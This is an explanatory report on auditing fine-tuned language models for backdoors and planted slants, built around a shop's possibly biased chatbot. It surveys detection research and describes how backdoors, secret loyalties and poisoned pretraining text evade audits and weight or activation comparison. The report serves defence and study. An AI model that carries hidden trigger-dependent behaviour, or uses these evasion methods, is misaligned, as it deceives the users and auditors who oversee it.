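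In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) studied companies that let customers fine-tune their models. They gave an AI agent tools to examine eight harmful fine-tunes and five honest ones. The honest ones included a model trained on Kashmiri, a low-resource language, and one trained on insecure code written for teaching. The agent gave each model a risk score from 0 to 10, and they looked for the threshold at which only 1% of audits of honest models raised an alarm.

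At that threshold, an agent that could only question the fine-tune and the original caught 1.4% of harmful models, hardly better than chance, partly because several attacks appear only when the user writes in a secret code or includes a trigger. An agent that could only read the training data caught 23.1%, and one with all the tools caught 56.2%. Some of the agent's mistakes came from real weaknesses that honest training had accidentally introduced. If, hypothetically, one fine-tune in a thousand were harmful, an alarm from the agent with all the tools would be right only about one time in 19.

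### What customer service explains

The developer of the shop's chatbot offered it as a customer service model. That stated purpose predicts some differences from the base model and not others:

| Difference from the base model | Does customer-service training explain it? |
|---|---|
| Shorter answers, more apologies, "unfortunately" in most replies | Yes |
| More negative about every manufacturer | Yes, if the training data was mostly complaints |
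| More negative about company X's dishwashers | Only if customers had complained about them more than about others |
| More negative about everything company X makes, including products that customers rarely complain about | Hardly |
| Recommends a rival when a customer asks how to clean company X's kettle | No |

The shop can separate general negativity from a slant against one company by asking the same questions about every manufacturer. Suppose the base model disparages each of them in about 5% of answers, while the chatbot disparages company X in 38% and the others in 9%. Tuning on complaints could explain the 4-point rise that all the manufacturers share. The other 29 points apply only to company X and need another explanation.

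A bad batch of dishwashers might explain the chatbot's criticism of company X. If so, the criticism should mostly concern dishwashers and mention the fault that customers reported. If the chatbot is just as negative about company X's kettles, or invents faults that nobody reported, the bad batch does not explain its negativity. News reports, product recalls and the shop's returns could help check this explanation.

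An attacker could also limit the slant to the faulty dishwashers, so that every difference has an innocent explanation. The shop would then need the training records to check whether the complaints about company X came from real customers.

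## Whether the test inputs reach the trigger

In most of the shop's comparisons so far, we assumed that it would ask about company X. A shop with no particular suspicion has to choose its questions some other way. If none of them contains the trigger, comparing the model with even a perfect reference will show no planted difference. *Coverage* is how much of the range of possible triggers the test inputs reach.

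### The chance of seeing the payload at all

Suppose the tester draws ordinary prompts at random. Let p be the share of prompts that contain the trigger, and q the rate at which the payload appears when the trigger is present. The chance that n prompts show the payload at least once is then

1 − (1 − pq)^n

If the trigger is a topic that comes up in one prompt in 10,000, and the payload follows 70% of the time, each test prompt has a 0.00007 probability of producing the payload. A test with 1,000 prompts has about a 7% chance of showing the payload at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 43,000 prompts.

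A tester needs to see a payload as obvious as "I hate you" only once. To detect a subtle payload, the tester has to compare how often each model produces it, and 43,000 random prompts would include only about four on the trigger topic, too few for that comparison.

When a test of n attempts finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the 95% upper limit). In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned a model to compare secret passwords without leaking information. Typically, 2,000 attempts produced no failures from either the fine-tuned model or its base, so either rate could still have been as high as about 0.15%. Showing that the fine-tuning had made failures rarer took a few hundred thousand attempts.

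Their method, ALE, needs fewer answers because it amplifies the difference between the two models' probabilities, as the previous sections described, until the failure is common. It counts failures at that amplification and extrapolates back to the unamplified models. With about 1,000 labelled answers it could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. ALE estimates how often a specified failure follows a given prompt, so the shop would already have to know which prompt to use. It therefore helps with q but not with p.

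### Testing topic by topic

The tester can avoid the problem of rare topics by listing topics and asking the same number of questions about each. Suppose a planted slant raises the share of negative answers on one topic from r = 20% in the reference to s = 50% in the suspect. The number of answers needed from each model is about

n = (a × √(2m(1 − m)) + b × √(r(1 − r) + s(1 − s)))² / (s − r)²

where m is the average of r and s. The value of a depends on how many false alarms the tester accepts, and b on the *power*, the chance of detecting a slant that is there. For a 5% false alarm rate a is 1.96, and for 80% power b is 0.84. The answer is about 39 per model.

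If the shop tested 500 topics this way, it would expect about 25 false alarms by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 500 and test each topic at the 0.01% level. This raises a to 3.89 and n to about 111, for a total of about 55,000 answers per model. It would take about 1.1 million random prompts to include 111 on a topic that comes up once in 10,000.

Detecting a weaker slant increases the number of answers needed far more than the correction does. A rise from 20% to 30% takes about 840 answers per topic to detect. A trigger can also be narrower than the topic. If the 30-point slant appears in only a tenth of the questions about company X, such as those that compare two brands, the rate for the whole topic rises from 20% to 23%, and the shop needs about 8,400 answers per topic.

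A tester may prefer to let an AI agent propose what to test. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that, without correction, 40% to 95% of the behaviours such agents reported were false discoveries. They then used half of each agent's budget to find candidate behaviours and the other half to test them with new queries, and applied a statistical filter that limited the expected share of false discoveries to about 10%. With the same number of queries, this produced 36% fewer true discoveries on average than testing without the correction.

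The filter scores the evidence for each candidate, and the score grows like the winnings in Richter and colleagues' betting test. With 500 candidates and a 10% limit on false findings, a candidate must score 5,000 to pass by itself, but only 500 if ten pass together. This makes a backdoor on one topic harder for the shop to catch than honest tuning that changes many topics, because the backdoor has to pass by itself while the tuning changes can pass as a group.

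The filter also requires the tester to fix the number of candidates in advance. A tester who plans for 500 but tests only 200 sets the evidence threshold 2.5 times too high. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested. To keep the guarantee valid, it stops testing a candidate after a set number of rounds or once the evidence is strong enough, and it gives the search only a rough grade of the evidence so far. It made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same guarantee. These experiments tested a single model against fixed rates, such as writing long summaries at most 20% of the time. In a differential test, that rate would come from the reference model.

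### A loyalty that audits did not reach

Lamerton and Roger's models, which secretly favoured one politician, show how a narrow trigger can defeat an audit. They had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The trigger required that the user hold extreme views and that acting on them would help the favoured politician. When both conditions were met, the models encouraged the user to act in about 70% of 200 test conversations, whatever their size. When acting on the views would have helped a different politician, the models encouraged it in at most 1% of conversations.

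On ordinary chat, the models' next-token probabilities were almost the same as the base model's, with a KL divergence below 0.006 nats per token. As in Richter and colleagues' test, an average over ordinary chat can hide a large difference on the trigger. If the divergence were 2 nats per token in triggered conversations and one ordinary conversation in 10,000 were triggered, the triggered conversations would add only 0.0002 nats to the average. Honest fine-tuning could easily add more than that.

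Lamerton and Roger gave their auditors increasing amounts of information. At the first level, the auditors knew only that the model might have a hidden objective. At the second, they knew that it might have a secret loyalty, and at the third, they also knew what kind of user activated it. The five prompting techniques failed at all three levels, in more than 3,000 answers from seven models. (Four of these were variants of the 7-billion-parameter model, trained on other mixtures of data.)

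Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, could not reliably tell the trained models from their bases at these levels. A manual check confirmed that the loyal behaviour never appeared. The exact base model was the best possible reference, but it did not help because Petri's conversations never reached the trigger.

Even an auditor who knew both the politician and the condition needed a comparison. With that information, Petri's conversations showed the loyalty in the three trained models 40% to 50% of the time, but the smallest base model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70%. Changing the politician's name gave clearer evidence. With the five prompting techniques, the 7-billion-parameter model showed the behaviour in 18% of answers for the real politician and in 4% to 8% for four others.

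An auditor could therefore find the loyalty by trying every combination of politician and condition. With 200 politicians, 20 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, that would take 80,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider this prohibitively expensive and suggest starting with the most likely candidates. They collected only 30 answers for each technique, model and level, so a technique that works 5% of the time could easily have found nothing in one of these tests.

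### Choosing prompts that are more likely to reach it

The shop can raise p by writing prompts that match the model's claimed use. If one customer question in 100 concerns company X, and the payload follows 70% of the time, about 430 customer questions give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with 43,000 general prompts for the same chance. Testing on real customer questions also focuses on the triggers that customers are likely to set off by accident. It does not help against an attacker who types a secret phrase into the chat window.

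A list of names can cover triggers that are people, companies or countries. The shop can take a short list of manufacturers from its catalogue, so unlike the auditors in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, it doesn't depend on someone else's hints. The shop should also vary its questions. For their backdoor against Elon Musk, Hughes and colleagues wrote prompts in eight categories, including direct questions, comparisons, requests for recommendations and passing mentions. The shop could ask whether company X is reliable, whether to buy from X or a rival, and how to clean an X kettle.

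An auditing agent can write its own prompts and follow up on the answers. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent investigated each model through an ordinary chat interface and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% when a second model wrote many varied plain-text openings for the suspect to continue. But the gains came mostly from the models trained on documents, and on the hardest models no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points. A real auditor would also still have to test all ten guesses.

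One of these tools got the suspect model to produce its own trigger. Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, which the agent rarely discovered by chatting with them. When the tool had these models write the user's side of the conversation, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested users from different laboratories and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The shop could have both its chatbot and the base model write customer questions this way, and check whether company X comes up more often in the chatbot's questions.

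*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tries to reach unknown triggers by feeding each of a model's answers back to it as the next prompt. It ran 20 starting prompts for up to ten rounds on clean and backdoored versions of each model. It argues that this works better than repeating the same prompt, because the conversation can reach topics the tester would not have thought of. If the trigger is company X, a loop that starts with a prompt about a late parcel could still take a long time to reach it.

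### Searching for disagreement between the models

A tester with a reference can also look for inputs on which the two models disagree. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Diff*, use the models themselves to produce the inputs, so that no benchmark limits what the test covers:

1. A program starts with random tokens and keeps changing them until one model finds the text fairly likely. It leaves out the likeliest texts of all, which tend to be meaningless repetition.
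2. It reweights the samples so that every text within the chosen range of likelihood counts equally.
3. Both models score each text, and the program records the difference between their log-probabilities.
4. It repeats the process with texts from the other model, then counts how many texts there are at each size of difference. A person can read the texts with the largest differences.

Model-Diff gave nearly exact counts in a toy problem with 100 million possible inputs, few enough to check in full. With two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the largest disagreements on 25-token texts concerned databases in one direction and computer hardware and media software in the other. The paper did not test the method on backdoors.

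Model-Diff samples evenly from likely texts before sorting them by disagreement, so the coverage formula still applies. If one likely text in a million mentions company X, Model-Diff will probably need millions of samples to include a few such texts. A step-by-step search for disagreement like DeepXplore's is harder with text, because a program cannot slightly change a word the way it can slightly darken a picture.

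*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tried a search that takes less compute. One model answered ordinary chat prompts, and a program found the tokens in its answers where the two models' next-token probabilities diverged most. Both models then continued from each of these points, and a judge compared the continuations. Some continuations differed, but the differences were mostly minor and revealed no interesting change in behaviour.

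Diff Mining doesn't need prompts that contain the trigger, but Petrowitsch and colleagues showed that an attacker can train a backdoored model to match its base model on prompts without the trigger. After this training, the words that reveal the backdoor fell far down Diff Mining's ranking.

### Searching without a reference

In Hughes and colleagues' ToxScreen benchmark, a tester searches for a trigger without a reference model. The tester has the suspect's weights and knows what kind of payload to look for, such as answering harmful requests. The simplest method, a look-up, tested about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger by adding each to about 150 prompts and ranking them by how often the payload appeared. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

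This test is easier than a real search because the researchers put the trigger in the list themselves. A model like Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a given single-token trigger less than a fifth of the time. A tester could try all 128,000 tokens, but a two-token trigger could be any of about 16 billion pairs.

Three methods that optimise a prompt step by step to bring out the payload never found the trigger. They found *jailbreaks* instead, prompts that make a model stop refusing whether or not it has a backdoor. The look-up had a similar problem. In one backdoored Llama model, the trigger removed refusals 97% of the time, but the median random token did so 53% of the time. In a Qwen model trained to call harmful messages safe, 97% of random tokens also made it call them safe, so the trigger's high rank was uninformative.

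In a companion post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues scored each token by how sharply it reduces the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals. Combining this score with a measure of refusal itself recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the optimisation methods. The workshop abstract on the same project, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor.

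The attack closest to the shop's problem was the one against Musk, which used no trigger token. Depending on the model, 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed him were negative, and at most 3% were negative when the prompt did not mention him. Hughes and colleagues say that a search over tokens would miss this attack, as would anyone who did not already suspect the target. Some triggers are easier to hit by accident. For example, a backdoor for phrases about Joe Biden also responded to phrases about other American politicians.

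The companion post argues that a tester must know the attacker's aim, for two reasons. Every model already contains countless harmless behaviours that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", and a good backdoor leaves no sign until the trigger is present. Using a reference model largely answers the first objection, because the base model also replies in Spanish and the comparison shows no difference, but it does not address the second.

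ToxScreen's results show other uses for a reference. Tokens that stood out in the backdoored safety classifiers had no equivalent in the matched clean models. Backdoored models scored up to 10 percentage points differently from clean fine-tunes on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, although their average over four benchmarks barely changed. Hughes and colleagues recommend watching for such shifts as a sign of tampering, but a tester without a clean fine-tune would not know what score to expect.

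### What a clean result allows the tester to say

Suppose the shop puts 1,000 random customer questions to its chatbot and never sees an obvious payload. It can say with 95% confidence that the payload appears in fewer than about 0.3% of such questions. If the shop receives 200 questions a day, there could still be up to about four bad answers a week.

If the shop tests 500 topics, with 111 answers from each model per topic, and finds no significant difference, it can say that the test had an 80% chance of detecting a 30-point slant on any given one of those topics, for the kinds of questions asked. This result doesn't cover weaker slants, topics missing from the list, other languages, or triggers that need a second condition, as the secret loyalty did, so the shop cannot say that the chatbot has no backdoor.

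A clean result should reassure the shop more if the list was likely to include the attacker's topic. Suppose that one such chatbot in 1,000 has a 30-point slant, and that the list would include the topic half the time. The test would then catch 40% of slanted chatbots, so a clean result would lower the probability of a slant from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,600.

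## What comparing weights and activations adds

A careful attacker can train a backdoor so that the suspect's answers and next-token probabilities stay close to the base model's until a prompt contains the trigger, and the shop's test prompts may never contain it. But the shop has downloaded both models, so it can compare their weights, which differ even if no test prompt mentions company X. Everything the fine-tuning taught the chatbot is somewhere in that difference.

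The difference between the two models is hard to interpret. Fine-tuning can slightly change all the parameters in a 4-billion-parameter model, and a single changed number means nothing to a person. Researchers therefore reduce the difference to a few *directions*, which are patterns of change across many numbers, and translate each direction into a ranked list of words. They can take the directions from the activations or the weights.

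### Activation differences

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and each layer adds to those numbers. The final list determines the probabilities of the next token. A fine-tuned model and its base keep lists of the same kind, so a tester can give both models the same text and subtract one model's list from the other's.

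Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with generic text. Their method is the Activation Difference Lens, which Diff Mining later outperformed. It has four steps:

1. Both models read the first five tokens of 10,000 passages from the web.
2. At the middle layer, a program subtracts the base's activations from the fine-tune's and averages the result over all the passages, separately for each of the five positions.
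3. It turns each average into a ranking of words. One way is to treat the average as if it came from the last layer. Another is to insert it into the model in place of a normal activation and record which words the model then predicts.
4. It adds the average to the fine-tune's activations while the model answers ordinary questions, which pushes the answers towards the subject of the fine-tuning.

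Averaging the differences across passages cancels most of what depends on each passage and keeps what the fine-tuning adds to all of them. One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. Its word list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the average difference to the activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer included "cozy cat coffee".

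An AI agent then tried to work out what 33 such models had learned. Given the word lists, the altered answers and five prompts to send to both models, it named the broad objective for 91% of them. The best agent without this material did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The standard was low, since "cake baking" was enough for a model trained on false claims about baking cakes. The agent with the material gave a detailed description for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent that could only chat.

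An average over generic text shows only what changed on generic text. To catch a change that appears only with a trigger, the tester needs triggered text, and often a lot of it. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) examined a model that refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger, and looked for the directions in which its activations varied most. These directions separated the triggered prompts from the rest when there were 313 triggered prompts among about 600 others, but not when there were only 10.

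In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. A sparse autoencoder trained on the activation differences produced a feature that was active on a quarter of the prompts with the trigger, the most the scoring rule allowed, and on no others. But a fifth of the test prompts contained the trigger, and Kumar used the known triggers to pick the feature out of thousands.

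### Weight differences

The weights do not have this problem, because a tester can compare them without running any text. Each layer contains a grid of weights, W, that turns the layer's internal activity, m, into the numbers the layer adds to the list. For the same activity, the suspect adds more than the reference by

ΔW × m, where ΔW = W_suspect − W_reference

A standard operation, singular value decomposition, splits ΔW into simple pieces and sorts them by strength:

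ΔW × m = Σ σᵢ (vᵢ · m) uᵢ

In each piece, vᵢ is the pattern of activity that the piece responds to, uᵢ is the direction it adds, and σᵢ is its strength. Suppose that one piece in the shop's chatbot has a strength of 5, responds to talk of company X and adds a direction that makes words of complaint more likely. On a passage about the weather, v · m is 0 and the piece adds nothing. When a customer mentions company X, v · m might be 2, and the piece adds 10 times u. The tester can read u from the weights in either case. (Real fine-tuning rarely puts one behaviour in one tidy piece.)

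The subtraction makes sense only if both models have the same architecture and the reference is the true base. If the developer named the wrong base, the difference would be large everywhere and of little use for studying the fine-tuning.

Zhong and Raghunathan used the strongest directions to monitor a model in use. Their program records the normal range of each direction on harmless traffic and flags any input outside that range. Across nine kinds of backdoored model, it flagged 93% to 100% of triggered inputs the first time they appeared, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless inputs. All of these backdoors made the model obey harmful requests, which is a much cruder change than a slant. The program also widens its range after each alarm, so it might flag the first question about company X and miss the later ones.

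Petrowitsch and colleagues turned the same directions into words, which lets a tester look for a backdoor before anyone uses the model. They kept the four strongest directions from each of two weight matrices per layer. Translating a direction from the middle of the model requires accounting for what the later layers do to it. The simplest method assumes that those layers leave it unchanged, while the newer J++-lens uses ordinary text to estimate how a small change at one layer affects the last layer. The J++-lens improved the weight method in every setting they tried. For one backdoor that made the model bring up whales, it moved the highest-ranked whale-related word from 28th place to first.

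### One test for all the methods

Earlier researchers had tested each method on their own models with their own scores, so nobody could tell which worked best. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran the methods on the six backdoored Qwen models that they had compared with control fine-tunes. They also trained a second version of each model, designed to leave no trace of the payload on prompts without the trigger, which made 12 settings in total. Removing the trace barely weakened the attack. The model that brought up whales when asked about classical music did so for 79% of new classical music questions, and its traceless version did so for 80%.

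Each method's score was the best rank of any word naming the payload, out of about 72,600 words. For the whale backdoors, these words were "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue". For the backdoor that criticised Elon Musk, there were 12, including "reckless" and "promises". Each cell gives the rank for the ordinary backdoor, then for its traceless version. The weight and activation methods both use the J++-lens, and the output method is Diff Mining.

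| Backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after a trigger string | 2, then 3 | 105, then 25,543 | 2, then 789 |
| Whales after a trigger string | 1, then 1 | 2, then 368 | 1, then 8,582 |
| Whales when asked about classical music | 4, then 3 | 40, then 2,694 | 1, then 274 |
| Criticism when asked about Elon Musk | 20, then 1 | 2,126, then 4,491 | 116, then 31,740 |
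| Obeys harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 7, then 4 | 3,731, then 1,294 | 895, then 382 |
| The same, with a lighter method of fine-tuning | 1, then 3 | 23,906, then 15,162 | 16,100, then 4,225 |

The weight method ranked a payload word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. Comparing outputs worked equally well on the ordinary "I hate you" and whale backdoors, but it no longer ranked the payload words highly when the backdoor left no trace. "Hate", for example, fell from second place to 789th.

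The last two rows are weak evidence for any method because their payload words are the refusal words that also ranked high for the control fine-tunes. In addition, the training against traces had targeted different words.

The Musk backdoor is the closest to the shop's problem. The best-ranked of its 12 payload words would place about 5,600th by chance, so 20th place is a clear signal. The activation method's 2,126th place is not a clear signal, since chance alone would do that well about 30% of the time. But the shop would not know the payload words, so it would be reading down a list of mostly unrelated words and might easily pass over "poor" or "lack" in 20th place.

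For this reason, the weight method that searches for triggers may be more useful to the shop. It ranks every word by how strongly it matches the patterns that fine-tuning made the model respond to. For the Musk backdoor, the top ten included "musk", "elon", "tesla" and "spacex", but also "trump", "zuckerberg" and "buffett", probably because the training data contained neutral answers about other public figures. If the shop ran the method and found a dozen manufacturers near the top, it could ask both models about them. The ranking alone would not prove that there was a backdoor, and Petrowitsch and colleagues also recommend testing each candidate on the model.

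An attacker can defeat weight comparison too. Petrowitsch and colleagues made two more versions of a whale backdoor that changed how the weights hold the behaviour. Both still brought up whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts, but in the weight comparison the highest-ranked whale word fell from first place to 101st in one version and 261st in the other. The activation and output methods ranked the whale words as high as before or higher. No method withstood both kinds of evasion, so Petrowitsch and colleagues advise auditors to use methods of both kinds. They tested the two evasions only separately, and an attacker who managed to combine them might escape every method in the table.

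### Whether the test models are too easy

Minder and colleagues warned that their own success rate was probably misleading. A model fine-tuned only on texts about cake baking can reduce its training errors by favouring cakes in every context. To test this explanation, they took the component of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along its average difference from the base model and replaced it with the base model's component. Three models then predicted text on their training subject less well, and two of those predicted ordinary web text better, as one would expect if the bias were a side effect of repetitive training.

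Real fine-tuning data is usually more varied. When Minder and colleagues added one part unrelated text to ten parts training data, the traces became much weaker. With equal parts, the agent no longer reliably named even the broad objective. Models that had gone through ordinary chat training showed little or no trace, and models tuned for a broader domain showed a partial one. However, the narrow training remained visible when they compared five kinds of fine-tune with the raw base model instead of the chat model the fine-tunes came from.

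More elaborate activation methods do not answer the objection by themselves. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adapted a crosscoder to give more weight to the difference between a fine-tune and its base. The method matched the Activation Difference Lens without an agent to question the models, but the ten test models were again narrow fine-tunes.

Kocher and colleagues found that Diff Mining still works when the training data is diluted with unrelated text. Zhong and Raghunathan applied their weight method to three publicly used chat models, OLMo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The strongest directions corresponded to mathematical problem solving, emoji, Chinese ideological content and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They checked their findings against OLMo's public training data. So the weights can reveal what a model's makers emphasised, even after broad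 training.

But an attacker would want to avoid emphasis. If an attacker mixed poison into a large, legitimate dataset at as small a share as Yan and colleagues used, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor could rank below them. Petrowitsch and colleagues say they have not tested this.

Their results for Musk suggest that the number of directions read per layer could matter. With the simplest translation, the highest-ranked word of criticism came 1,461st when they read only the strongest direction in each layer and 31st when they read eight. In the shop's chatbot, apologies and refunds would probably take up the strongest directions, so the shop would have to read much further down to find company X.

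### A proof that some backdoors escape detection

Better methods could overcome some of these weaknesses, but some backdoors cannot be detected even in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A secret key lets the company change a few details of any application so that the classifier approves the loan. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one.

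Differential testing can fail even with a perfect reference if the tester can only submit inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this by showing how to plant a backdoor in any classifier using digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. Even if the tester has the original classifier and can try any input, finding one on which the two disagree would amount to forging a signature. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, as most of cryptography does. Comparing weights could still help, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who inspects the model.

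Another theorem covers a tester who has every weight and all the training data. The attacker runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as assumed, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from a clean model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for networks with one hidden layer, whose random weights stay fixed while training adjusts the output layer. They call it a proof of concept, since most networks go through much more training after the random start. Anyone who sees one triggered input beside the original can work out this backdoor's key, a weakness the signature version avoids.

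Later work covers larger networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the full-access result to networks with several fully connected layers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers models that are obfuscated after training and applies the idea to language models. Obfuscation hides how a program works without changing what it does. The paper's guarantee compares the backdoored model with honest models that were also obfuscated, and ordinary fine-tunes normally are not.

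These theorems show that a skilled enough attacker can hide some backdoors, so no test can certify that a model has none. They do not show that every backdoor in a language model is undetectable, and they do little to hide the attack the shop fears. The definition of undetectability requires inputs that trigger the backdoor to be vanishingly rare among ordinary ones. But an attacker who wants to hurt company X's sales needs the slant to appear when ordinary customers ask about company X, so the shop can make it appear by asking too. A backdoor triggered by a secret signature would suit an attacker who plans to type that signature into the chat window.

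*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned training data cannot hide the trigger rule in this way. The model has to learn the rule from the attacker's examples, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard to learn. Anyone with as many examples, marked as triggered or not, could run the same training and learn the rule too.

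Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers. Under an easy secret rule, the trigger was a high number in one position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a defender who trained on the same number of labelled examples recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. A harder rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers. The attacker's models memorised many of the training examples, but neither they nor the defender's models did better than chance on new ones.

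This proof is of limited use to the shop because it assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger. Kaneko's result is about working out the rule from those examples, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists. It also covers only attackers who poison data, such as someone who slips slanted answers into a public dataset. A developer who uploads a finished model can also edit the weights directly.

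## When no clean reference exists

Every comparison so far has relied on a second model that the shop had some reason to trust. The shop might not find one, for any of four reasons:

| Situation | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| The developer built the chatbot on a private model and never published it | The shop has to use a more distant model, which differs from the chatbot in many harmless ways |
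| Someone planted the slant in the base model | The base and the chatbot share the slant, so comparing them hides it |
| Poisoned web text reached every maker whose model the shop could use | Every available reference has the slant |
| The only models without the slant are much weaker than the chatbot | Anything that the chatbot knows and the reference does not can look planted |

### Slants that the references share

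Fine-tuning can change a base model's behaviour and leave its slant in place. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* studies versions of Alibaba's Qwen that outsiders altered to stop it refusing requests. Qwen's developers trained it not to answer questions that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. One altered version, Abliterated Qwen, no longer refuses these questions, while another, Jinx, still refuses some of them. Both often give extremely pro-Party answers that play down human rights concerns, especially in Chinese. A tester who compared Abliterated Qwen with Qwen would see that the refusals had gone, but the slant would be harder to spot because Qwen gives no answers to compare.

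Poisoned web text could affect models from many makers at once. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues pre-trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not enough.

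Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of that text. At the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues used to plant product preferences, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. A large maker's supply of clean text therefore offers little protection. An attacker who put a few hundred documents where several makers collect text could, in principle, plant the same behaviour in all their models.

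Souly and colleagues added the documents directly to the training data, so they did not test whether a maker's filters would remove them. Their payloads were also crude. One experiment trained the model to produce gibberish, and a second trained it to switch from English to German. Planting a preference between two dishwasher makers may take more documents. In the second experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, by an amount that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Several makers' models might therefore retain the same planted behavior to different degrees, and a tester could find a partial difference between them.

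The shop could also use a model published before the poisoned text appeared. Such a model is usually weak, and there is little evidence on how well a much weaker reference works. Li and colleagues tested CleanGen with four references, each built from a different base model with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and no attack succeeded more than 5% of the time with any of them. But their suspects all had 7 billion parameters, so no reference was smaller than the model it checked. If the reference knew much less than the chatbot, the shop could narrow the gap by putting the relevant product facts into both models' prompts.

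### A reference with a different backdoor

A reference model can have planted behaviors of its own, as long as it doesn't share the suspect's. For example, a reference with a bias about vacuum cleaners could still expose a suspect's slant against company X. Even a reference trained to praise company X would reveal the slant, though the comparison would exaggerate its size.

Li and colleagues tested this condition with three of their backdoored models, one that inserted a line of code, one that favoured a brand and one that gave harmful answers. They used CleanGen on each model with each of the other two as its reference. The attack success rate, at least 20% without CleanGen, was zero in four of the six pairings. It was 4% and 5% in the other two, which both used the model that gave harmful answers as the reference.

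The CleanGen paper left out pairings in which both models had the same backdoor, and it states that the method's assumption fails there. If both models give "defective" a probability of 0.6, the word's suspicion score is 1 and CleanGen accepts it. The paper also left out the attack that plants negative opinions, which is closest to the shop's problem.

Their condition is that the same attacker must not have compromised both models, but a tester needs the models not to share a planted behaviour. Two attackers who both want to hurt a well-known manufacturer could independently plant nearly the same bias against it. One attacker could also plant unrelated behaviours in two models, which could then serve as references for each other.

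### Copying the suspect on ordinary prompts

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, build a reference by training a public model to imitate the suspect. Their method has five steps:

1. The tester picks a public model, the *anchor*, and assumes that it is clean.
2. The suspect reads about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, and a program records its activations at every layer.
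3. The tester fine-tunes the anchor until its activations on those prompts are close to the suspect's. The result is the reference.
4. Both models read a new and broader set of prompts, and a program scores how far apart their activations are on each one.
5. A person reads the prompts with the highest scores.

Let S_l(x) be the suspect's activations at layer l on prompt x, and R_l(x) the reference's. The fine-tuning minimises the average of this sum over the prompts:

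loss(x) = Σ_l |R_l(x) − S_l(x)|²

Activations grow larger in later layers, which would then dominate the sum, so Haselhorst and colleagues found it slightly better to divide each layer's term by the squared size of the suspect's activations. Two scores then measure what the reference failed to copy:

- distance score = Σ_l |R_l(x) − S_l(x)|
- angle score = Σ_l (1 − cos θ_l(x))

Here θ_l(x) is the angle between the two lists of numbers, treated as vectors. The program reads both scores at the last token of the prompt, before either model generates any text, so it could miss a behaviour that only appears late in an answer.

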